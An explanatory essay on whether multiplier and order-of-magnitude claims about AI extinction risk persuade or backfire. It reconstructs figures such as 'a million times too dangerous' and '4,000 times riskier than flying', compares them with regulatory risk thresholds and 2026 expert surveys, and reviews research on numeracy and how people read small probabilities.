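# Do Ratio and Order-of-Magnitude Claims About AI Risk Persuade or Backfire?

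## What are ratio and order-of-magnitude claims, and what would count as persuading or backfiring?

A multiplier is a statement that one risk is some number of times as large as another, usually one that society already accepts. Scientists and campaigners who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) use multipliers to convey the scale of the risk, claiming for example that AI is a million times too dangerous or 4,000 times riskier than flying. Others use orders of magnitude, which are factors of ten, so a risk three orders of magnitude larger is 1,000 times larger. Most such claims rely on someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, which people in the field call p(doom).

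That term reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people inside AI labs can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear a safety alarm, much as they would if Boeing's head of safety announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

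The researchers themselves give some support to the laboratory reading. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has offered a range of 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Two critics worry that this caveat gets lost, though neither measured how audiences interpret such figures. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people take "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, similarly complains that the figure sounds scientific and gives the claim unearned authority.

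### Absolute and relative risk

A probability is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). For events that recur, such as plane crashes, analysts can check the probability against a count. For an event that has never happened, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes it will happen. Percentages and the 1-in-X format are two ways to write the same probability, so 10% is 1 in 10.

Absolute risk is the chance that something will happen, and relative risk is that chance compared with another. *Words or numbers?*, a review of research on how to describe side effects, recounts a British health scare in 1995 that shows why the difference matters. Press reports and letters to doctors stated that a new generation of contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The absolute increase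 was 0.014%, or 14 extra cases for every 100,000 women. Both descriptions were correct, since a 100% increase that adds 14 cases is a rise from 14 to 28.

A relative figure leaves out the baseline, so readers have to guess it. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how well readers do this. They worked with the BBC to publish two versions of a real news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and the other said that 9 in 100 frequent eaters received the diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 of the rest. Readers who saw only "50%" then had to guess the absolute figures. Their median guesses, 17 for the higher risk and 9 for the lower, were close to the truth, but individual guesses varied widely. For the higher risk, the typical guess was off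 by 11 points, while the typical reader of the absolute version remembered the right number. People fill in a missing baseline from what they already know, which varies from person to person.

Multipliers for AI risk are harder for listeners to interpret than medical relative risks. A medical relative risk compares one harm in two groups of people, whereas "4,000 times riskier than flying" compares two unrelated hazards, and the listener has to know how risky flying is. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives that figure as a 1-in-30-million chance of death per flight. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 1 in 7,500, which looks modest beside Hubinger's 10%, though it is unclear whether the two hazards cover comparable periods of time.

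### Six ways to state one danger

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within the next ten years, or roughly 1% a year. The table expresses this risk in six forms. It uses 1 in 100 million a year as the accepted risk, the less strict of two limits that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave to Whitworth (2025) in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*. It also assumes 300 people per airliner and a world population of just over eight billion.

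| Form | The danger in that form | What the listener must know or accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare percentage | There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. | Where the number comes from |
| 1-in-X | There is a 1-in-10 chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. | Where the number comes from, and that a larger X means a smaller risk |
| Multiple of an accepted risk | The yearly risk of extinction from AI is about a million times what society should accept. | The accepted level, and why it is the right one |
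| Everyday equivalent | AI is as deadly, on average, as 700 full airliners crashing every day for ten years. | That the average stands for a single event that may never come |
| Expected deaths | AI will cause more than 800 million deaths in expectation. | That "in expectation" means probability times deaths |
| Point on a logarithmic scale | On a scale where each step up means ten times the risk, AI stands six steps above the accepted level. | That steps multiply and do not add |

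A bare percentage omits the outcome, deadline and conditions it refers to. Hubinger's figure covers the death of all humans and has a deadline. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, by the campaign group PauseAI, cites an average estimate of 14% among AI researchers. That figure covers "very bad outcomes", of which extinction is one example, and applies only if somebody first builds a superintelligent AI, meaning one vastly more intelligent than people. It has no deadline. Scribner notes that some speakers also use "doom" to include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Extinction means the death of all or nearly all people, and catastrophe a smaller mass-death event, and the two can have very different odds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that AI systems in a forecasting project put the chance of AI killing about a billion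 people by 2030 below 0.5%.

Safety limits are often expressed as 1-in-X odds, so the format is familiar to people who regulate hazards. According to Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell used it to compare an acceptable extinction risk of 1 in 100 million, like that from an asteroid, with the risk closer to 1 in 10 that some AI chief executives acknowledge.

Stating AI risk as a multiple of an accepted risk combines two judgments, how dangerous AI is and how much danger people ought to tolerate. Russell told Whitworth that if society accepts a nuclear meltdown at 1 in 10 million a year, it should accept extinction only at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, and that AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Someone could agree with his estimate of the danger and still reject his limit. Noetel instead bases his benchmark on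 public expectations. In his survey of 933 Australians, 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.

Noetel also compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day. The comparison is easy to picture, but it turns a chance of one immense event into a steady run of smaller ones. People would see the crashes happening, while the chance of a single AI catastrophe produces no daily deaths that might change their minds.

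Expected deaths help people compare ways to use their effort. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. People know the logarithmic scale from earthquakes, where each whole step in magnitude means ten times the ground motion. The scale fits risks that span many orders of magnitude on one line, but it shrinks a millionfold gap to six steps.

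### What a message can change

A warning can change how likely its audience thinks the danger is, how worried they feel, how much they trust the speaker, which policies they support and what they do. Researchers measure these outcomes separately because they do not reliably change together.

Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues ran pre-registered experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, summarised in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Open communication about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept a vaccine but more willing to trust. A researcher who measured only acceptance would have concluded that the message failed. An AI warning that quotes a huge multiplier could have the opposite effect, making people judge disaster more likely but trust the person who quoted it less.

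A more persuasive format need not reduce trust. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 57% of patients facing hypothetical choices would choose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% when they read it in absolute terms. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, people picked the most trustworthy of four vaccine messages, and similar shares chose the one that gave only the relative benefit (29.0%) and the one that gave benefits and harms in absolute terms (28.3%). Fewer people (19.1%) chose a message that made the vaccine look better by giving its benefit in relative terms and its harms in absolute terms.

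Belief and action also don't always go together. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety before he had decided how worried to be, and he gives that uncertainty as his reason for joining. He also admits that he long avoided reading about the subject, for fear of what he would owe his grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. This is one man's account, but it suggests that a very high number could lead some people to avoid the subject before it changes their estimate.

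Opinion surveys measure these outcomes but not what changed them. In Noetel's survey, 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Both figures are useful for planning a campaign, but they cannot show whether hearing "4,000 times" changed anyone's answer.

### Backfire, and what people mistake for it

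A message backfires when it moves its audience in the opposite direction from the one intended, compared with a control group. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to read either a warning about AI or nothing about AI, then ask everyone for the probability of an AI catastrophe. If the control group averages 8% and the readers average 12%, the warning has persuaded readers, raising their estimates by four percentage points. If the readers average 5%, it has backfired, lowering their estimates by three points. Without the control group, researchers couldn't safely draw either conclusion, because opinion may have shifted between one week of September 2026 and the next for many reasons besides any one post.

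The choice of control group also determines whether a study can measure the effect of the ratio itself. Comparing people who read "a million times too dangerous" with people who read nothing can't separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of thinking about AI extinction. The comparison group needs to read about the same danger in another form, such as a percentage or a warning in words alone. Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, used words alone when he warned in the same week as Hubinger's post that "most people could die", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

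The meaning of "intended" also depends on the speaker's aim. Harford points out that people make predictions to start a conversation, grab attention or build a reputation, as well as to guide decisions, and a number that serves one aim may defeat another. Whether a message backfires also depends on the listener's prior estimate, the probability they would have given before hearing it. Someone who starts at 30%, hears an expert say 10% and comes down to 20% has learned from the expert, but if the expert wanted to raise the alarm, the same movement counts as backfire.

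Backfire in the strict sense, where unwelcome evidence hardens existing opinions, has proved hard to find. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, formally defined it and looked for it in three large survey experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. They found none, even under conditions that theory suggested would favour it, and a later list of eight corrections, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, does not change that conclusion. They studied political and social opinion, not AI. Measurement problems explain some earlier reports of backfire. For *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, researchers repeated a study that had reported backfire, but added questions before the message to compare with those after it. They also used several questions for each outcome, because single questions are often unreliable and can themselves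 produce apparent backfire. They did not find the effect again.

Smaller effects of this kind do occur on particular outcomes. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* found that short videos teaching people to spot manipulation generally helped, but some viewers became worse at recognising honest content and more willing to share certain manipulative posts. A study that tests many outcomes will find a few that move the wrong way by chance, so it matters whether the researchers named the outcome in advance.

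People often use "backfire" for other outcomes, such as a message having no effect or reducing trust in the speaker. If two groups average the same, the message may have had no effect, or a small study may have been too imprecise to detect a change. Trust in the speaker can fall whatever happens to the judged likelihood of the risk. Axios reported that many people cast Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing before Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Both complaints are about the speaker, and they don't show whether the people who made them now think extinction is more or less likely.

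Polarisation is a widening gap between groups. If a warning raises one political camp's estimates by five points and lowers those of an equally large camp by five, the average doesn't change, but the warning has backfired in the second camp. The gap can also widen without any backfire, as when one camp's estimates rise by ten points and the other's by two. Climate researchers have often used "backfire" for messages that strengthen right-wing opposition to climate action. The replication in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* instead found some drop in left-wing participants' intentions to act for the environment, though the researchers caution that such results may arise because participants guess a study's purpose.

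### Whose minds

Most of this evidence comes from laypeople, and often from particular groups of them. Guess and Coppock ran two of their three experiments on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Four in five of the BBC readers in Farmer and colleagues' study had a university degree. But AI warnings are also meant for elected politicians, civil servants who draft rules, and professionals who assess security threats.

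Politicians have to consider how voters and donors will react to a number as well as whether it is true. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, convened a briefing for senators on AI's dangers after the September posts, but his response is weak evidence of how an undecided legislator would respond. A civil servant may accept an estimate and still need a defensible method behind it before writing it into a regulation. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, argues that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, so anyone who sends it a multiplier is addressing an institution that already has a position to defend. Security professionals are used to planning for unlikely disasters, and may be less likely than laypeople to dismiss a small probability, or more likely to dismiss a large, unsupported one.

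Experts do not necessarily respond differently, however. Farmer and colleagues describe a study in which doctors and patients judged whether a new drug was effective. When the fall in deaths was given as an absolute figure, 68% of doctors and 67% of patients agreed that it was. When the same fall was given as a relative figure, 94% of doctors and 90% of patients agreed. The format swayed doctors about as much as patients. Officials may read numbers as these doctors did and still differ from the public in what they can do with them.

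## Where do the multipliers come from, and do they hold up?

A multiplier is someone's estimate of the danger from AI divided by the level of danger that society accepts. The result depends on both numbers and, less obviously, on the length of time each one covers. Russell's "100,000 to a million times" and Noetel's "4,000 times" were both presented to the public without the calculations behind them, but anyone can reconstruct them with a calculator and see which choices determine their size.

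### Russell's million

In Whitworth's interview, Russell gives the multiplier and its denominator, an acceptable extinction risk of between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year, but not the numerator. Just before this, Whitworth lists some possible numerators: 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. None of them has a time frame. Whitworth also describes p(doom) as the probability of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which includes more than extinction, while Russell's limit is for extinction alone.

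The missing deadline matters because the limit is yearly. If the risk is the same every year, p, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. For a total risk of 10%, that chance is 0.9, so p = 1 − 0.9^(1/n). Over ten years, p is 1.05%, and dividing it by the limit of 1 in 100 million gives slightly over a million. The table repeats the calculation for other periods.

| Period that the 10% covers | Yearly risk | Multiplier at a limit of 1 in 100 million | Multiplier at a limit of 1 in a billion |
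| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (10% treated as a yearly risk) | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |
| 10 years | 1.05% | about 1 million | about 10 million |
| 75 years | 0.14% | about 140,000 | about 1.4 million |
| 100 years | 0.105% | about 100,000 | about 1 million |

The bottom row matches both ends of Russell's range, so he may have had in mind something like 10% over a century, or a flat 1 in 1,000 a year, though he may have reached the range another way. The "million" that people repeat requires either the strictest limit or a 10% chance within a decade. Someone who divides 10% by 1 in 100 million without first converting the 10% to an annual risk gets ten million, nearly 100 times the multiplier for 10% over a century. Replacing Pichai's 10% with Amodei's 25% makes much less difference, raising the ten-year multiplier from about 1 million to 2.8 million.

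The assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time is doubtful. Russell compares a future with superintelligent AI to the whole world boarding a plane that takes off and never lands. If the comparison holds, this kind of danger is low before take-off and high soon after, so a yearly average overstates the risk now and understates it later.

The denominator, an extinction limit of 1 in 100 million, is Russell's judgement, and the nuclear figure supports it only loosely. Koch's account of Russell's argument gives the accepted meltdown risk as 1 in a million a year, ten times the figure in Whitworth's interview, but the extinction limit is the same. Shortform (2025), summarising Russell's podcast interview with Steven Bartlett, also gives that limit.

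The limit doesn't follow from counting deaths either. If a meltdown killed 8,000 people, a number chosen for easy arithmetic, extinction would kill about a million times as many. Equalizing expected deaths would therefore mean setting the extinction limit a million times lower than the meltdown limit, at 1 in 10 trillion a year. Russell sets it only 10 to 100 times lower. A limit based only on expected deaths would be far stricter than 1 in 100 million a year, which some readers may already find absurdly strict.

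### Queensland's 4,000

Noetel compares the risk from AI with the roughly 150 deaths a year on commercial flights, and says it is at least 4,000 times higher according to forecasters and 30,000 times higher according to AI experts. Multiplying these figures out gives 600,000 deaths a year for the forecasters and 4.5 million for the experts. His image of five Dreamliners crashing every day matches the lower figure, at about 330 people per aircraft. The crashes and the 4,000 multiplier therefore express the same estimate, and a listener who hears both should count them as one piece of evidence.

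Noetel reports that forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 between 2% and 12%. One way to estimate annual deaths from that range is as follows, though he may have calculated differently. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of the 8.2 billion people now alive, 820 million would die, and a 2% chance of that is 16.4 million expected deaths. Spread over 75 years, that is about 220,000 deaths a year, compared with the 600,000 to be explained. It is 1,500 times the aviation figure, well short of 4,000 times.

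The gap closes if some of those catastrophes are extinctions, which kill ten times as many people. Reaching 4,000 requires about 0.4 percentage points of the 2% to be extinction risk, and reaching 30,000 requires about 3 points of the 12%. The reconstruction therefore depends on whether the forecasters and experts gave extinction odds near those values, which are at least plausible given their odds for catastrophe.

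If it is right, most of each multiplier comes from the risk of extinction. About 70% of the expected deaths behind "4,000 times" would come from a 1-in-250 chance that everybody dies, and nearly 80% of those behind "30,000 times" from a chance of about 1 in 30. Without extinction, the multipliers would fall to 1,500 and 8,700. If every catastrophe were an extinction, they would rise to 15,000 and 87,000. The comparison with airlines suggests a steady, familiar danger, but human extinction would be unprecedented.

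The aviation half of the comparison is firmer, though Noetel's figure of 150 deaths a year is low. Learmount (2026), in *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis*, counts 420 deaths in 11 fatal accidents in 2025. Dividing by 420 instead of 150 lowers the multiplier from 4,000 to about 1,400. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, reported by Energy Daily, found a risk of one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings between 2018 and 2022, against Noetel's 1 in 30 million per flight. Noetel's two figures are consistent, because 150 deaths at 1 in 30 million means 4.5 billion boardings a year. At the MIT rate, the same traffic would produce about 330 deaths and a multiplier of 1,800. With so few accidents in a year, one or two large crashes can double the toll, so an average over several years would have been a better divisor. These corrections cut the multiplier by more than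 half, but it stays in the thousands.

Changing the unit changes the multiplier far more. Each row below assumes 600,000 expected deaths a year from AI and, unless it gives a death toll, a 1 in 30 million risk for flights.

| AI side | Aviation side | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World deaths in a year | 150 deaths | 4,000 |
| World deaths in a year | 420 deaths, the 2025 toll | 1,400 |
| One person's risk in a year | One flight | 2,200 |
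| One person's risk in a year | Ten flights | 220 |
| One person's risk from now to 2100 | One flight | 165,000 |

All five calculations are correct. Noetel's headline corresponds to the first row, so on his numbers each person's risk from AI is about 1 in 14,000 a year, not the 1 in 7,500 that comes from multiplying his risk per flight by 4,000.

The two multipliers can also be compared in expected deaths per year. Russell's limit of a 1-in-100-million annual chance of extinction allows about 80 expected deaths in a population of 8.2 billion, and Noetel's benchmark allows 150. These limits differ by less than a factor of two, so the gap between "4,000" and "100,000" comes mostly from the estimated risk from AI. A flat 1-in-1,000 annual chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, 14 times Noetel's 600,000. Choosing between the multipliers therefore depends mainly on how likely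 extinction is.

### What the Australians agreed to

Noetel's benchmark is based on the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) 2025, in which 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the survey's technical report to 26 November 2025.

Noetel's article reports that result without the wording of the question, and "expect" is ambiguous, since people may predict that a train will be safe or demand that it be. He also doesn't suggest that respondents saw a figure such as 1 in 30 million before they answered. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that a new technology should be as safe as an airliner, so a share close to 100% is unsurprising.

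The trade-off questions are more informative because they make respondents weigh safety against other benefits. A ten-year delay that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% had 80% support, and even a 50-year delay had majority support. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to human lifespans. These answers are cautious, but under the assumptions above, a 0.5% risk of catastrophe by 2100 is about 360 times the aviation benchmark, and a 1% risk is about 730 times. Respondents who backed the delay were choosing the better of two options, so their answers don't show that they would be content with 0.5%. Still, up to half of the sample was open to a 1% risk if the benefits were large enough, which is hard to reconcile with 94% wanting AI to be as safe as flying.

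Other questions in the survey concern the direction of policy and provide little information about the level of risk. With no middle option, 74% of respondents worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. When asked to choose, 72% put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. Someone could hold both views and still think the "4,000 times" figure is nonsense.

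The airline standard has also changed a great deal. According to the MIT study, the risk between 1968 and 1977 was one death per 350,000 boardings, about 40 times the recent rate, and passengers still flew. The risk they tolerated depended partly on what engineers could achieve at the time and on how much they wanted to travel, and a comparison with today's record ignores both.

### What regulators write down

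Regulations are a better place to look for an accepted level of risk. A risk threshold is the highest level of risk that a regulator or society treats as acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator uses two levels, a hundredfold apart. It treats a member of the public's risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

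The risk of 1 in 14,000 a year behind "4,000 times riskier than flying" falls between the two British lines, about 70 times above the comfortable one and just below the forbidden one. The estimate behind "30,000 times", about 1 in 1,800, is about five times the forbidden line, and Russell's implied 1 in 1,000 is ten times that line. Ten times the nuclear regulator's limit is still alarming, but that multiplier is four orders of magnitude smaller than the one in "100,000 times too dangerous".

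Russell's plane that never lands can be checked against the aviation rule in a similar way. A year has 8,760 hours, so a plane that flew all year at exactly the American limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of catastrophic failure that year. A 10% risk spread over ten years is about 1,200 times as high per year, and a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk is about 110 times as high.

Russell can fairly answer both comparisons by pointing out that the British limit protects one person living near one plant and the American limit protects one aircraft, while extinction would kill everybody at once and leave nobody to recover. That is a good reason for a stricter limit, but his is nearly 900 times stricter than the American limit would be for a plane that never landed, and that factor doesn't come from any regulator's rule. He is asking for a new standard, and NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning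 In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that he urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence.

Nobody had written such a limit for AI when Koessler and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. In their example of what one might look like, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Companies had instead been defining capability thresholds, which are abilities that a model may not have without extra safeguards. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations for the computation used in training. At a summit in Seoul that year, sixteen companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the wording let them choose which kind of threshold to use.

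Koessler and colleagues prefer risk thresholds in principle, because capabilities and computation are only proxies for harm. In practice, they would not let a risk threshold decide anything alone, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold, work out which model capabilities would cause the risk to exceed it, and then mainly monitor those capabilities. They also warn that a hard limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

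In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five mature industries, including nuclear power and aviation. They found that all five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees, meaning assurances that a particular event cannot happen under specified conditions. In one arrangement they sketch for AI, developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. A multiplier would then be a routine finding, the ratio of an audited estimate to a published limit. Russell and Noetel's figures include neither an audited estimate nor a published limit.

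### The estimates of 2026

The next round of multipliers will probably come from two large expert surveys published in 2026, whose definitions of catastrophe are very different.

The first of them, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), comes from researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, see their peers' reasoning and then revise. The anonymity was meant to limit the influence of individual interests (UQ News, 2026). In three rounds in late 2025 (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five kinds would stay above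 10% and all 24 above 5%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines a catastrophic outcome as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or less tangible civilisation-scale harm, such as the collapse of democratic norms. An outcome could therefore count as catastrophic without killing anyone. The headline figures are means, so a few very high answers can raise them.

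Russell's limit is for extinction, so a campaigner would be careless to divide a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years (about 2.1% a year) by that limit and call AI "two million times too dangerous". The aviation comparison depends on how many people a catastrophe kills. If each one killed exactly a million people, the same forecast would mean about 21,000 expected deaths a year, or 140 times aviation's 150. If it cost $100 billion and no lives, there would be no deaths to compare. The 18 risks can't be added together either, because a single AI-enabled cyberattack could count under several headings. Treating them as independent would give about an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030.

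MIT's summary states that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" and make action mandatory. This is plausible for frameworks that limit mass-casualty accidents, but it is not true of every limit. Spread across the world's population, a 2.1% yearly chance (about 10% over five years) of a million deaths gives each person a yearly risk of about 2.5 in a million, close to the level the British nuclear regulator calls broadly acceptable.

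The other survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) between 19 May and 10 June. It defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

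The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Under the assumptions of the Queensland reconstruction, and counting only the minimum 10% of deaths, the multiplier is about 1,500 in the slow future and about 7,300 in the fast one, so anyone who quotes either figure is also making a forecast about the speed of AI progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's total catastrophic risk to AI in the fast future, and about 30% in the slow one.

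The institute also asked about a much smaller event, an AI-driven one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance by 2031 at 25% or less. These estimates seem inconsistent with those of the Delphi panel, whose members gave at least a 10% chance by 2030 to each of 18 kinds of catastrophe, most of which had a threshold far higher than 50 deaths. The Delphi definition includes harms to democracy and privacy that the institute's question leaves out, which may explain part of the difference. The choice of experts and the use of means probably explain some of the rest. A campaigner can therefore change the multiplier by a large factor by choosing one survey over the other, even when quoting it accurately.

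### A guess over a measurement

Critics of p(doom), including Gold, complain that nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The complaint applies more strongly to a multiplier than to a bare percentage, because the division combines a guess with something engineers have counted or tested, which makes the guess seem more authoritative. The 10%, for example, is a person's judgement, while airline deaths come from accident reports. Touzet and colleagues explain that better estimates are hard to produce because there is no historical record, outside researchers lack access to the systems, and even developers cannot fully explain the inner workings of the models they train. They add that most published attempts at estimating AI risk measure what models can do, which is only an input to a risk estimate.

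A ratio is no more precise than its less certain term. If the risk over ten years might be 10%, 1% or 0.1%, then Russell's multiplier might be a million, 100,000 or 10,000. In the reconstruction above, changing one assumption about how many people a catastrophe kills moved the "4,000 times" figure between 1,500 and 15,000, yet the figure sounds as if someone measured it to within a few hundred.

The 1 in 10 million figure for reactors is also a calculation, since nobody has run reactors for ten million years. Engineers break an accident down into component failures and combine their probabilities. They can test the pumps and valves and revise the figure when a component fails more often than they assumed. Nothing comparable yet supports the estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI.

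The best reply to the objection is that companies have to make decisions even without good estimates. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it starts a large training run or releases a model, whether or not it has written that level down. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that this much risk was acceptable all along.

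The reply supports the claim that the risk exceeds Russell's limit better than it supports any particular multiplier. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI this century at 1 in 10,000. Spread evenly, that is 1 in a million a year, still 100 times Russell's looser limit. To say that AI meets the limit, the sceptic would have to put the chance for the century below 1 in a million, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence about a technology nobody has built. According to Koch, Russell wants developers to be required to show that the risk of losing control is below the limit before they deploy a system, and the multiplier is a way of saying that they haven't.

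If Russell's argument is a demand for proof, it holds for almost any estimate of p(doom). But it is also less informative, because almost any technology that could conceivably cause extinction would fail the same test, whether its true risk were 10% or 1 in 100,000. The size of the multiplier would then reflect how little anyone can prove, and a listener who hears "a million times" has no way of knowing that.

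## How do people read small probabilities written in different ways?

A listener who hears that AI is "a million times too dangerous" has to compare two probabilities, roughly 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million a year. Since the late 1980s, psychologists have studied how people read such figures, mostly in the context of illnesses, drug side effects and lottery draws. The wording can change people's reactions even when the probability is the same, though the evidence for some of the best-known effects is weaker than their reputation suggests, and two of them change reactions in opposite directions. None of these experiments was about AI, so any lesson for AI warnings is an inference from other fields.

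### Who can do the sums

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. Researchers measure it with short quizzes. Schwartz and colleagues wrote one with three questions, and Lipkus and colleagues extended it to eleven. Okamoto, Kyutoku and colleagues gave both quizzes to 300 Japanese adults and compared the results with those of the original American participants (*Health numeracy in Japan*, 2012).

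| Question | Answer | Correct in the US | Correct in Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which is the biggest risk: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10? | 1 in 10 | 78% | 95% |
| If the chance of a prize is 1%, how many of 1,000 ticket-holders will win? | 10 | 60% | 82% |
| If the chance of infection is 0.0005, how many of 10,000 people will catch it? | 5 | 49% | 69% |
| If 1 ticket in 1,000 wins a car, what percentage of tickets win? | 0.1% | 21% | 73% |

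Both groups did worst on the smallest probabilities. Russell's limits for extinction start at 1 in 100 million, five orders of magnitude below the chance in the car question. More than one in five Americans failed to pick 1 in 10 as the biggest of three risks, and people who can't do that are unlikely to understand a comparison between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 million.

The quizzes are too easy for well-educated people. The typical Japanese participant answered every scored question correctly, so the test could not distinguish good performers from very good ones. Psychologists developed the Berlin Numeracy Test, which covers a wider range of difficulty, partly to solve this problem. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, combined a version of it with four other questions in a survey of 2,500 British adults, and only about 9% reached the top score.

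These scores predict who makes mistakes. Cooper and Vallée-Tourangeau (2020), in *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, report that Peters and colleagues showed in 2006 that numeracy explains differences in people's grasp of risk that education and general intelligence do not. More numerate people were also less affected by framing, meaning their judgement changed less when the same fact was worded differently. The Japanese study found the same thing with its easy questions. People in the lower half of the scores rated a surgical risk differently depending on whether they read a survival rate or a death rate, while people in the upper half did not.

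Numeracy alone may not be enough to read probabilities correctly, however. Klaczynski (2014), in *Heuristics and biases*, tested 216 American undergraduates on four kinds of probability problem. Numeracy improved their answers only if they also scored fairly high on general ability and on a questionnaire about how carefully they liked to think. Someone who could convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage in an exam may not bother when they hear the number on the radio, and those who do may still interpret it to suit their politics.

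### The pull of the bigger number

Ratio bias is the tendency to judge 10 in 100 to be more likely than 1 in 10 because 10 is larger than 1. Kirkpatrick and Epstein (1992) let people bet on drawing a red ball from either a small urn or a large one with the same odds, and they tended to choose the large one. Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) then lowered the odds for the large urn. When it had 9 red balls in 100 and the small urn had 1 in 10, 61% of participants in one experiment and 54% in another still chose the large urn. When it had 5 in 100, half the chance of the small urn, 23% and 34% did. Many of those who chose the large urn did so after the researchers had told them the probabilities.

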